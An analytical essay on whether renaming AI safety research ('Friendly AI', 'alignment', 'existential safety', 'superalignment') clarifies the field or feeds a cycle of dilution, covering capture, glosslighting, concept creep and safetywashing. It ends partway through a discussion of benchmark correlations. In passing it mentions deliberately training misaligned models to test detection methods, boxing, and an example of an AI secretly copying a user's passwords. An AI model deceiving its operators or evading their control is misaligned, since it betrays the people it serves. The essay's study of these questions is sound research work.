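# Whether renaming AI safety research clarifies the field or restarts a cycle of dilution

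## The names in dispute and the two claims about renaming

Since about 2001, a small and then fast-growing group of researchers has worked on preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing human extinction, mass deaths, or a loss of human control over AI systems. The group has never settled on a name for this work. They first called it "Friendly AI", then "AI safety" and "AI alignment", and since 2020 researchers have also tried "existential safety", "AI notkilleveryoneism" and "superalignment". Researchers made at least two of these changes because they felt the current term had come to cover too much, above all the ordinary work of making commercial AI products behave well.

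People use the name of a research field to search for papers, advertise jobs and describe grant programmes, so the choice of name has practical effects. When two groups use one name for different work, a funder can pay for one kind while believing it has paid for the other. Even specialists lose track of what the names mean. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on existential risk from AI for years, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* a colleague who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

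### Two kinds of work in the same laboratories

Catastrophic-risk work is research meant to prevent AI from causing human extinction, loss of human control or mass death. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set out a plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Part of the plan was to deliberately train misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers do not want, and check whether the team's methods detected the worst cases. The purpose was to learn whether developers would notice a dangerous system, not to make models for sale.

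Product safety is work that makes a deployed AI system follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and avoid offence or error. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, did not follow instructions because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text in material scraped from the internet. As Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last line unfinished, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern with "Pomme". Alignment techniques then trained the model to act as if it wanted to follow a plain request, which made it a product people could use without setting up such patterns.

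Companies therefore have an obvious commercial reason to do product safety, which partly explains why the two kinds of work are found together. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment work matters both commercially and for safety. It advises governments and other bodies acting in the public interest to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accident or misuse risks, which implies that some alignment work does not.

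The two kinds of work also share methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. OpenAI gave this as an example of its current techniques for aligning AI, but expected those techniques to fail with a superintelligence because people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. It also described the new team as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT and on risks such as bias, disinformation and overreliance. So OpenAI was running both programmes, and the word "alignment" could describe much of each.

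Researchers disagree about how much near-term safety work helps existential safety. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, used the example of self-driving cars, which at the time put individual lives at risk but did not threaten the species. A safety technique developed for these cars could help with far more powerful systems if it carried over to them. If it did not, it could do harm by giving people a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger added that problems most people class as ethics, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI systems affect the world on a large enough scale. Stephen Casper, replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accepted Christiano's worry that the public might come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive", but rejected the general notion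 that existential safety work and near-term work are disjoint. The distinction is therefore usable, but some research falls on both sides of it.

### The sequence of names

- 2001, "Friendly AI": Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it for the design of an artificial mind, human-level or beyond, that would act benevolently.
- Around 2015, "AI safety": on Krueger's account, a bid to make catastrophic-risk work respectable by grouping it with everyday problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.
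- From 2014–15, "AI alignment": a name for the technical problem of building an AI whose goals match people's closely enough that they could safely delegate to it.
- By 2020, "existential safety": a name for keeping humanity's survival distinct from the safety of present-day systems.
- By March 2023, "AI notkilleveryoneism": a deliberately blunt coinage, meant to leave no room for milder harms.
- July 2023, "superalignment": OpenAI's word for getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent.

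The dates overlap because a new name seldom replaced the old one. In a March post, MIRI (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)", with the older name in brackets. The names have also not declined in a steady order. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific. He now finds that people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers a larger set of concerns.

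A name can have problems other than being too broad. People used to divide the field into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", and Krueger objects that this wording assumed existential risk was far off, which he never thought right. He attributes some more recent rebranding as "AI security" to politics, saying the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss it. By his account, that rebranding was not a response to dilution.

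### Two meanings of "alignment", and three words for what happens to a label

Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its operator or designer wants. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguishes this from competence and argues that competence may improve with time while alignment remains a separate challenge. An AI assistant that misreads a date and books the wrong flight has failed at the task but may still be intent-aligned. If it books the right flight but secretly copies the traveller's passwords for its own purposes, it is competent but not intent-aligned.

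Outcome alignment, the broader sense, means building advanced AI so that running it produces good results in the world. "Friendly AI" already had something like this breadth, since *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines such a system as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". An AI can meet the narrower standard and fail the broader one. For example, Krueger suggests that AI systems might end up aligned with companies that care about profit and not fundamentally about people, or that a small group might use obedient systems to stage a coup. Researchers disagree about which meaning "alignment" had first, and the answer bears on whether its meaning has changed.

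Industry use added a looser meaning of "alignment" once large language models (systems like GPT-3, trained on vast amounts of text) became products. AI researchers began using the word to mean, roughly, getting the models to do what we want. Krueger contrasts this with getting the models to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want simply because it lacks some knowledge, and a developer who supplies that knowledge has not changed what the model is trying to do.

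A label broadens when it comes to cover more kinds of work, or milder harms, than its first users meant. This can happen without anyone being at fault. A contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log observes that "alignment" is an old word that has been gaining new meanings and broader uses for decades. The contributor was reminded of the Coalition for Aligning Science, which has an initiative on autism and uses the word in a sense that did not come from AI companies.

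Capture is broadening driven by parties who gain from being seen under the label. A laboratory might, for example, describe an improvement in its chatbot's manners as alignment research. If its engineers simply talk that way, the laboratory has broadened the word, but if it chose the description because regulators, recruits or investors reward spending on alignment, it has helped to capture the word. The publication would look the same in both cases, so anyone who alleges capture needs evidence about who gained and what they did to gain it.

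A semantic treadmill is a cycle in which people coin a label, others broaden it, the first users abandon it, and the same thing happens to its replacement. The process must repeat to count as a treadmill, because a single word drifting and giving way to a better one is ordinary language change.

### The two claims

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 7 October 2022) that he tells people he cares about "alignment" rather than "safety". He added that the word "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he "may need a new one soon".

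He objected to "safety" for a different reason. He thought people took it to mean that researchers would succeed by building an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people) that was harmless and useless. His own standard allowed much more risk. He would call an AGI safe if it was powerful enough to matter and deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought "safety" described the wrong goal and "alignment" the right one, though "alignment" was losing its meaning.

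The first claim, which generalises from his remark about the treadmill, is that any safety word that gains prestige will be captured. Prestige brings money, recruits and goodwill, so companies and academics doing related work will adopt the word, and its meaning will widen until listeners can no longer infer that the work concerns catastrophe. The people who coined it will then move to another word, and if that one gains prestige, the same thing will happen again. On this view a better definition would not help, because the rewards for using a prestigious word would remain. A commenter on Soares's post, ThomasW, thought that "alignment" was "already broken". His evidence was InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, which its makers had presented as alignment although, as far as he could see, it did nothing to reduce existential risk. A safety word that won wide prestige and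 kept its narrow meaning would count against the claim.

People who hold the second claim care more about how useful a word is than how long it lasts. They say that a precise word lets researchers separate kinds of work that are otherwise confused, and that the confusion leads to bad reasoning about danger. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) welcomes the separation of "existential safety" from "safety" in ARCHES because it makes the risks easier to analyse. Krueger gives an example of the confusion. When a company announces that its model is very aligned, listeners do not know whether it means that the model seems well behaved or that someone has good grounds for trusting it. They may also conclude that humanity's chances have improved, which is a separate question. He thinks the various confusions around "alignment" all make the situation look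 better than it is. The second claim would be weakened if people who had the precise words kept making the same mistakes as people who lacked them.

Both claims could be true. A new name might be useful to a few hundred specialists for several years before anyone else wanted to use it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long the name stays useful and how much trouble the change causes. Commenters on Soares's post shared much the same complaint but drew different practical conclusions. ThomasW, despite his verdict on "alignment", wanted to keep "safety", because a newcomer who understands that AI systems can cause unintended harm can readily see extinction as an extreme case. Greg Colbourn proposed "AGI x-safety", with the "x" standing for "existential". Rob Bensinger was content with "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term.

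### What someone choosing a name has to decide

A research group, funder or editor considering a new name should first ask what went wrong with the old one. If "alignment" was broad from the start, a clear definition may be enough. If companies broadened it for gain, they may do the same to its replacement, so whoever chooses the new name has to predict who would want it and how easily they could claim it. The later replacements ("existential safety", "notkilleveryoneism" and "superalignment") are the closest thing to a test of such predictions.

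Whoever chooses the name then has to state which kinds of work it must distinguish, and check that two readers could use it to sort real papers in the same way. Research that serves both purposes, the kind Casper had in mind, will be hard to sort. The chooser also has to weigh the drawbacks of a new name, which splits the literature between two names, leaves some newcomers knowing only one of them, and requires funders to learn what the new one covers. The chooser can then decide whether to coin a word, add a qualifier to an existing label (as "AGI safety" narrows "AI safety"), or keep the label and define it at the start of each document.

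## How to tell what happened to the old word

There are three main explanations for what went wrong with a word such as "alignment" or "safety". Outsiders may have taken it over. It may never have had a clear definition, so each group gave it its own meaning from the start. Or the field's members may have broadened it on purpose, usually to win allies or respectability. More than one explanation can apply to the same word, especially at different times.

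It helps to start by collecting and dating the earliest written definitions. If they agree with each other and are narrower than current use, somebody has widened the word, and the next step is to find out who. If they conflict, or rely on undefined terms such as "good", the word had no fixed meaning to stretch. Motive is the hardest part to establish, because it takes an email, a funding application or a memoir in which somebody explains the choice.

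| Explanation | Earliest definitions | Who first used the word broadly | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by outsiders | Agree, and are narrower than current use | Companies or academics who arrived later | A gain from the label, and a decision to use it for that gain |
| Never clearly defined | Conflict, or rest on open terms | The first users, who already differed | Insiders who classify the same project differently |
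| Deliberate broadening by the community | Narrower than current use | Established members of the field | A statement that they wanted wider acceptance |

### What the first users of "alignment" meant

*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* argues that the goal of alignment is that "the AI does not kill everyone", and that this focus should stay undiluted. It also argues that a chatbot that keeps giving toxic and biased answers is not an example of misalignment. Christiano replied that "alignment" had never meant this, and he went through the early uses he knew of.

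Christiano first met the word in "value alignment", a phrase of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell meant bringing an AI's utility function, which is what it tries to maximise, into line with human values. As far as Christiano knew, MIRI first used the word in a paper that applied "aligned" to a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano himself used to write about "AI control", meaning getting an AI to try to do what you want. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger and MIRI, who proposed it as a synonym for the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom treated that as a principal-agent problem, in which the agent is an AI you built and the difficulty is getting it to serve your interests. All of these definitions cover more than whether an AI kills everyone. A superintelligent system that embezzled from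 its owners would be misaligned by any of them, even if nobody died.

The broadest early definition is in Yudkowsky's (2015) *AI alignment*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He defined the term as the "overarching research topic" of developing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. He described "advanced agent" and "good" as placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate. He also included the argument over how quickly an AI might gain capability after passing some threshold, a question for forecasters as much as for engineers.

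Christiano thought this was a terrible definition. As he read it, it covers all of AI ethics and ordinary work on making AI more capable, as long as that work helps future AI turn out well. He asked a commenter who defended the definition whether making an AI better at predicting the world would count. The commenter thought so, at least for predictions where a mistake could lead to an existential catastrophe. Christiano thought researchers should define the problem they want to work on and then argue separately that it matters. If they define alignment as whatever really matters, everyone will argue that their own work belongs. He therefore blamed the field rather than the companies, describing "a community being bad at defining and using terms". He added that people who accept such a broad definition cannot complain about linguistic drift.

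The dates matter because the commenter told the story in the opposite order. The commenter said that the broad meaning of "alignment" came first, that Christiano added a narrower one (probably without intending to), and that everyone should go back to the original. If this is right, an insider narrowed the word before anyone accused companies of widening it.

Christiano at first thought the Arbital entry was later than his own usage. Arbital showed no date on it, and the Wayback Machine did not index it until late 2017. He later accepted that it was earlier and that it showed some people had used the word very broadly. An archived copy is dated 26 March 2015, with an update on 27 January 2017. Older versions used the name "value alignment theory" and set the same goal of good real-world outcomes, so the broad meaning was not added later. But MIRI's paper *Aligning Superintelligence with Human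 Interests* is slightly older, dating from 2014, and the Wayback Machine had a copy by 3 January 2015. Christiano considers its definition basically the same as his, since it concerns the goals a system pursues. So one small institute had produced a narrower and a broader definition within a few months, and neither settled what "beneficial" or "good" meant.

Christiano also argued that people did not use the broad definition in practice. He said every topic under the Arbital heading fitted the narrower definition, with one borderline exception about whether a machine intelligence might contain suffering minds. The list of topics in Arbital's *AI alignment* mostly supports this. It includes corrigibility (whether an AI will let people correct it) and how to oversee a system as it learns a task. But it also has entries on AI arms races and on how life from Earth could achieve most of its potential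 value "whether by AI or otherwise", neither of which is about what an AI is trying to do.

Christiano's record is also less consistent than he suggested. He wrote that he had tried for six years to use the term in one way, which he now describes as working out how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. But in a document linked from a 2017 post, he had written that he meant building AI systems which "robustly advance human interests". These definitions differ because a system can try to do what its operators want without advancing anyone's interests. In that post, Vladimir Slepnev described AI alignment as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has goals aligned with humanity's, and included strategic research on social, economic and political issues. One commenter cited this as an example of the broad meaning, while another asked whether it wasn't the narrow one.

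Even the agreement to adopt the word involved a misunderstanding. Bensinger objected to "control" and, in an email thread, proposed "alignment" for the principal-agent problem between developers and the AI they build. Christiano later wrote that he thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. The definition in the emails included "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can do little damage whatever it wants, but Christiano's did not. In a later discussion they settled on a compromise that covered both preventing bad aims and coping with them. They mostly agreed not to worry about the difference, because nearly all the work at the time counted as alignment under either definition.

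A commenter writing as part of MIRI said the institute had coordinated with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" largely because it wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI". MIRI had always intended "Friendly AI research" to cover the full technical problem of making powerful systems safe and aimable, but "friendliness" made the problem sound like one of giving the AI nice values, so a more generic, "low-content" word seemed better. Russell, and later Christiano, had something different in mind, and the commenter acknowledged that MIRI had failed to sort this out with Russell. The result was "a messy patchwork of different definitions". The commenter did not accept that "alignment" had obviously been about intentions all along, pointing out that people call Russia and China aligned without supposing that either cares about the other as much as itself, and that engineers align parts that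 have no goals.

This explains why MIRI wanted a vague word, but it doesn't answer Christiano's complaint. A vague name needs a clear definition, and Yudkowsky had deliberately left his central terms open. As a result, insiders disagree about which projects count. The MIRI commenter counted as alignment research a project to make an AI superhumanly good at nanotechnology but too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators. Another participant found it "pretty sad" to call such work alignment, since the word naturally meant that the AI actually has good intentions. When two people with years in the field cannot agree on a case like this, the term has no settled boundary for outsiders to cross.

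Some evidence points to more order than this. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, the period that Yudkowsky and Bostrom dominated brought "a more standardised nomenclature". But people can share a vocabulary without sharing definitions. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, a writer who had learned the subject from those two still found that the standard for solving the problem "can be quite hazy".

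The early definitions in MIRI's paper, Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's entry and Slepnev's post all concern AI that is smarter than people, or at least highly advanced. They limit the kind of machine but not the kind of harm. Christiano's definition doesn't limit the kind of machine. He noted that if the control problem exists only for superintelligence, either nobody can do control research today, or each researcher has to make a controversial case that work on current systems will carry over. So Christiano, an insider, had extended the word to present-day models before companies had instruction-following chatbots to sell.

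### Whether companies captured "alignment"

This refutes the critic's history, because OpenAI had no narrow, settled meaning of "alignment" to dilute. The critic noted that Bostrom was plainly discussing existential risk, not gender bias, when he wrote of harm, but then conceded that "alignment" had probably never referred exclusively to existential risk. The critic still maintained that some of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability work, such as getting GPT to "better understand and follow instructions".

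Christiano split that example into two cases. Teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, but he would call it alignment to train a model to follow instructions it already understands. Going by Krueger's description in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, GPT-3 could already do the tasks, so it seems to belong mostly in the second case. OpenAI's label was therefore correct under the intent definition and wrong under the critic's. How a speaker labels the example shows which definition they hold, but it cannot show that anyone took the word over.

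The remaining question is motive. The critic recalled "Embrace, Extend, Extinguish", a strategy associated with Microsoft, OpenAI's major partner, in which a company adopts a shared standard, extends it in ways that favour itself, and leaves the original to die. The critic feared that OpenAI might extend "alignment" to many irrelevant factors on which it had a competitive advantage, and called this "Alignment-washing", after greenwashing. The motive is plausible, but the critic presented it only as a worry about what the company may be doing. A memo in which managers relabelled existing product work as alignment for the sake of investors or regulators would establish it, as would testimony from staff who had not thought of the work that way before.

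The order of events also weakens the case. Krueger says that before "alignment" became mainstream, people already used it for the existential safety community, for the problem of keeping AI from destroying humanity, and for any technical work on that problem. Industry did broaden the word after GPT-3 to include milder failures of ordinary products, but this added a meaning to a word that already had several.

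### Two meanings in use at once

A company can benefit from an ambiguous word without having changed its meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) takes this view. A word is polysemous when it has two or more related meanings, unlike "ball", where the ball you kick and the ball where you dance are unrelated. Polysemy is usually innocent, since people communicate well without settling on one precise sense. It is strategic when a speaker conveys different senses to different audiences, or conveys a sense that the speaker can later deny.

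LaCroix and colleagues call one form of this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a technically redefined term that evokes its familiar and often powerful meaning, but can retreat to the technical one. One of their examples is "alignment". In popular and policy discussion, they say, it suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. Researchers usually measure something much narrower, such as how highly a model's answers score with a reward model, a program that learns which answers people prefer. If a company announces that its new model is aligned, many listeners will take this as a statement about the model's values. If someone then asks for evidence, the company can reply that it was only reporting the scores. LaCroix and colleagues translate the term literally as how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developer or users.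 They think people could describe the problem more simply as a software bug or a design defect, as programmers in the older, logic-based style of AI would have.

An engineer who sincerely means the technical sense of a word can still glosslight, because LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to cover foreseeable effects and institutions that reward ambiguity. They compare glosslighting to coded political phrases such as "inner city", which people can repeat without knowing what the phrase was meant to signal. This makes glosslighting much easier to establish than capture, since an observer only needs to find a gap between the everyday and technical meanings and an audience that will predictably miss it. But the finding is also weaker, because it leaves open whether anyone widened the word for gain.

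A March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, shows how hard individual cases are to judge. It reports that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, across multiple measures including "spec compliance", roughly how well a model keeps to its developer's written account of how it should behave. A minister's adviser who read only that sentence might think that AI systems were acquiring good values, but the post goes straight on to say that the improvement is not enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable systems. I think this is an honest use of the narrow sense. LaCroix and colleagues would be less forgiving, since they hold that caveats and footnotes do not relieve people of responsibility when they keep using a term that outsiders will almost certainly misread.

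Their criticism also applies to the catastrophic-risk meaning. They think such vocabulary supports speculation about superintelligent systems acting against human survival, and so feeds panic as well as hype. Christiano had made a related complaint about his own community. The name "alignment" suggests pointing an AI in the right direction, while Yudkowsky's definition covers whatever is needed for a good outcome. Christiano suspected that combining the two implied, without argument, that pointing the AI in the right direction is the important thing. If he was right, the people who first promoted the word were already benefiting somewhat from its ambiguity years before it appeared in product announcements.

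### "Safety" measured from two starting points

"Safety" had a meaning, and its own specialists, long before anyone used the term "AI safety". Any claim that the word has broadened therefore depends on which earlier meaning one starts from, and the two most detailed accounts start from different ones.

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger says the community worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain respectability, deliberately broadening it to include ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda for practical failures in machine-learning systems. He thinks the broadening partially succeeded. Krueger was a founding research director of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described himself as a researcher in AI safety but not in AI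 existential safety. Krueger says people had popularised the term "AI existential safety" to fight the same dilution that had "seemed strategically useful a few years prior".

Krueger was there, which makes him a valuable witness, but he is interpreting other people's motives about a decade later. A statement from 2015 in which somebody proposed the word for this reason would be better evidence. The Arbital entry offers some support on timing. By its last update in January 2017, Yudkowsky was listing "AI safety" among the alternative names for the field, so these researchers were using the name at about the time Krueger gives. Yudkowsky disliked the name because he thought it understated how far the problem belongs to the design of the machine itself, not because it covered too much. He pointed out that there is no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down.

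Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers weigh how likely a harm is against how severe it would be, and the acceptable level of risk differs between industries. Fearnley and Habli chose this baseline because many people regard AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, because engineers in the field broadly agree on the meaning, and because international standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, embody it. By this definition, a self-driving car that does not crash is a central case of safety. Krueger uses that case as an example of what the community added to the word, but for Fearnley and Habli it is part of the original meaning, and existential risk is one of the additions.

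Their framework comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. Concepts expand in two directions, which match the two ways a label can broaden. In horizontal creep a concept spreads to new kinds of thing, and in vertical creep it spreads to milder cases. The standard example is bullying, which researchers in the 1970s defined as aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. Horizontal creep extended the word to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to online abuse. Vertical creep extended it to acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

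Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of expansion in AI. The main horizontal additions are systemic injustice and existential risk. The UK's institute listed effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, urged the government in 2023 to keep its definition of AI safety "expansive". For existential risk, they cite researchers and organisations who describe AI safety as the effort to prevent long-term catastrophe. The vertical change is a lower threshold for harm to health. Engineers used to count death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Researchers now include anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots, and some want safety benchmarks for models to cover mental health.

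The word's meaning could have expanded without anyone planning it. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the expansion to the technology, since a system that talks to millions of people can cause kinds of harm that a nuclear plant's control software could not. They also accept that scope is political, because it affects who gets funding and whose expertise counts. They decline to say whether the expansion is progress or regress, but they see two benefits. The first is that people assessing risk will consider how different harms interact. The second concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safe" can refer to many harms, developers should have to spell out which ones they have addressed. I doubt the second benefit will follow unless a regulator or customer insists on it, because a broad word also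 makes it easier for a developer to be vague.

The harms are easier to observe. The field has split into factions, with some researchers objecting to the inclusion of social justice in safety and others to the inclusion of existential risk. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also handling discrimination and retraining people who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli warn that, at worst, blurred boundaries permit "safetywashing", in which people present general improvements in a model's capabilities as advances in safety.

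They compare a definition from safety engineering with recent statements about AI, and they acknowledge in a note that this mixes change over time with the move from one context to another. The comparison shows that "AI safety" now covers much more than "safety" does in engineering, but not that the phrase "AI safety" began with the engineers' meaning and later drifted. If Krueger is right, the people who promoted the phrase around 2015 already had extinction in mind. The two accounts are compatible, since a group concerned with extinction could have borrowed a word from a much older discipline, kept its own concern, and welcomed the discipline's ordinary problems as well. Existential-risk researchers would then see the inclusion of car crashes as dilution, while an engineer could reasonably see those researchers as the newcomers.

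Others accuse technology companies. The muckrAIkers podcast episode *The Co-opting of Safety* argues that the companies have co-opted and weaponised the concept of safety, and contrasts its use in AI with real safety engineering. Companies may well have exploited a broad word, but if Krueger's account is accurate, people who cared about catastrophe had broadened it before most of those companies had a chatbot to promote.

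### What a new name would repair

The best explanation for what happened to "alignment" is that nobody clearly defined it, and industry later added a looser meaning that the public readily mistakes for a moral one. I put much less weight on capture, because the evidence for it is mostly about incentives. For "safety", the most likely explanation is that the community deliberately broadened the word, though this relies heavily on one participant's account. Engineers used the word first, which complicates any attempt to reclaim it.

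Renaming does little for a word that lacked a definition, and the history of "alignment" is an example. MIRI dropped "Friendly AI" because it suggested too narrow a problem, and Christiano dropped "AI control" when Bensinger objected to it. Both adopted "alignment" but had different ideas of what it covered, and each idea had been easier to understand under its old name. Distinguishing the two meanings helped. According to someone who argued with Christiano about the term, he switched to "intent alignment" for his meaning after their argument. The MIRI commenter, who had given up on a uniform definition of "alignment", also thought it was best to specify intent or outcome alignment where it matters. A group in this position could write the definition first, and then see whether it still wants a new word.

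A new narrow name is more useful when the old word was broadened deliberately. People who like the old word's breadth can keep using it, and the specialists can have a word of their own. Gal's choice of words is a small example. Because two phrases were available, colleagues in one institute could tell that he did not put himself under the narrower one. But the new name lacks the acceptance that the broad word brought. If the specialists later want that acceptance for the new name, they will be tempted to broaden it themselves.

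If companies have captured a word, renaming helps only temporarily, because the new word may become valuable to them for the same reasons. The choice of word can make a lasting difference when the problem is ambiguity between a technical and an everyday meaning. But a replacement that also sounds reassuring to the public will cause the same misunderstanding, even if it is defined perfectly and no company tries to exploit it.

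## How to predict whether a new word will be broadened too

The claim that any prestigious safety word will be captured is a forecast about words that nobody has coined yet. To judge it for one particular word, a chooser has to know which steps the forecast depends on and where it could fail. The steps are these:

1. A label gains prestige.
2. Using the label costs nothing. No one owns it, and no one can stop a group from putting it in the title of a paper.
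3. Groups doing neighbouring work adopt it, beginning with those whose work is closest.
4. The label tells readers less.
5. The first users leave for a new label, and the steps repeat.

The last step has happened at least once. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes "AI alignment" as a way to separate existential risks from the wider ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to mean. The poster had heard this preference only from people who worked on existential risk and belonged to the rationality community, the network of writers and researchers around LessWrong. So only a small group used "alignment" when those people moved to it. By October 2022, So8res expected to have to move to another word.

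### How this differs from Pinker's euphemism treadmill

The image of a treadmill was already familiar from discussions of polite language. In *The Game of the Name* (1994), a newspaper article, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people invent polite words for things they find distasteful, but each word becomes tainted by association and has to be replaced. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", which had once meant any care of the body, and then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge", meaning that a thing's bad reputation passes to its new name, which doesn't improve how people see the thing.

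Through those changes, the words always referred to the same room, so a guest who asked for the lavatory got the right directions. Speakers dropped each word because it had become unpleasant. "Alignment" has the opposite problem. It still sounds good, which is why companies want it, but a listener can no longer tell which kind of work the speaker means.

The two mechanisms lead to different forecasts. Pinker thought names for minorities would stop changing once society had achieved equality and mutual respect, so his treadmill stops when attitudes to the thing named improve. Loss through prestige speeds up when attitudes improve, because more groups then want the name. Either mechanism can affect AI labels. The politically driven move to "AI security" that Krueger describes is a case of taint, and neighbouring researchers had no part in it.

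A simulation by the linguist Gerhard Schaden suggests that words can lose their force and be replaced even when what they name carries no stigma. *Changes In Expressive Meaning* models speakers under social pressure to seem well disposed towards something. Each speaker signals as positive an attitude as listeners will believe, within limits near their real one. Listeners get used to these signals and start to discount them. Positive words lose force, neutral words start to sound negative, and eventually the most enthusiastic subgroup introduces a new expression, which restarts the cycle. This happens in the model whether speakers' real attitudes stay fixed or drift towards those they have been signalling, perhaps hypocritically.

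This comes close to the prestige argument if "well disposed" is replaced with "committed to preventing catastrophe". Outsiders claim as much commitment as they can get away with, readers discount the claim, and the most committed researchers coin a stronger word. It would also follow that the cycle could continue even if companies became more sincere. But Schaden was modelling attitudes to things such as minorities and food, and the abstract gives no rates. The model supports the idea that the mechanism is coherent, but it provides little evidence about how long a research label would last.

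Pinker fills a gap in the prestige argument by pointing out that people learn a word by witnessing other people use it. This explains how a label can lose its meaning even while a founding paper still contains the original definition. A newcomer who has read forty company announcements and one paper from the first users will take the companies' meaning as the normal one.

### What a neighbouring group gains

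Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" for the behaviour behind the third step, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. His opening example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in California. The preserve costs little to maintain, but Chevron spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl warned that his source for these figures was hostile to the company. He predicted that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to make their projects look alignment-friendly, and he thought this was already happening. For example, a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world had called this the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the training would collect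 feedback about people's preferences.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. Real safety work is hard and may be expensive, so companies have a reason to overstate how much they do. The methods it lists include publicizing a safety team while giving it little power, which deceives people but doesn't change what "safety" means. A company can also say "safety" when it means that its model is unbiased and not hateful, which does change what listeners come to expect the word to mean.

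Some people who adopt a label don't mean to mislead anyone. MathiasKB, a commenter on Scholl's post, left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament and later decided that he had been choosing work that looked like a contribution to AI safety. A critic of Vaintrob's post described a researcher who believes misaligned AI could cause a significant number of deaths but finds the arguments for extinction flimsy, and so directs a team towards near-term harms. That researcher is making AI safer and can fairly say so, but could still be accused of safetywashing. The forecast applies equally to sincere adopters, because it requires only that they benefit from the label.

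### How closely "safety" scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the same word more narrowly, as Fearnley and Habli do, to mean passing off capability gains as progress on safety. They wanted to know how easy this was. If scores on a published safety test rise whenever a model gets bigger, a company can train a bigger model, report the higher score and claim that its AI has become safer.

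To measure general capability, they first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. This weighting accounted for 70.8% of the variation. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. In the examples they printed, these scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

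Next they adjusted each safety benchmark's scale so that a higher score always meant safer, and used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on it with their ranking on capability. The correlation is 100% when the two rankings match and −100% when one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

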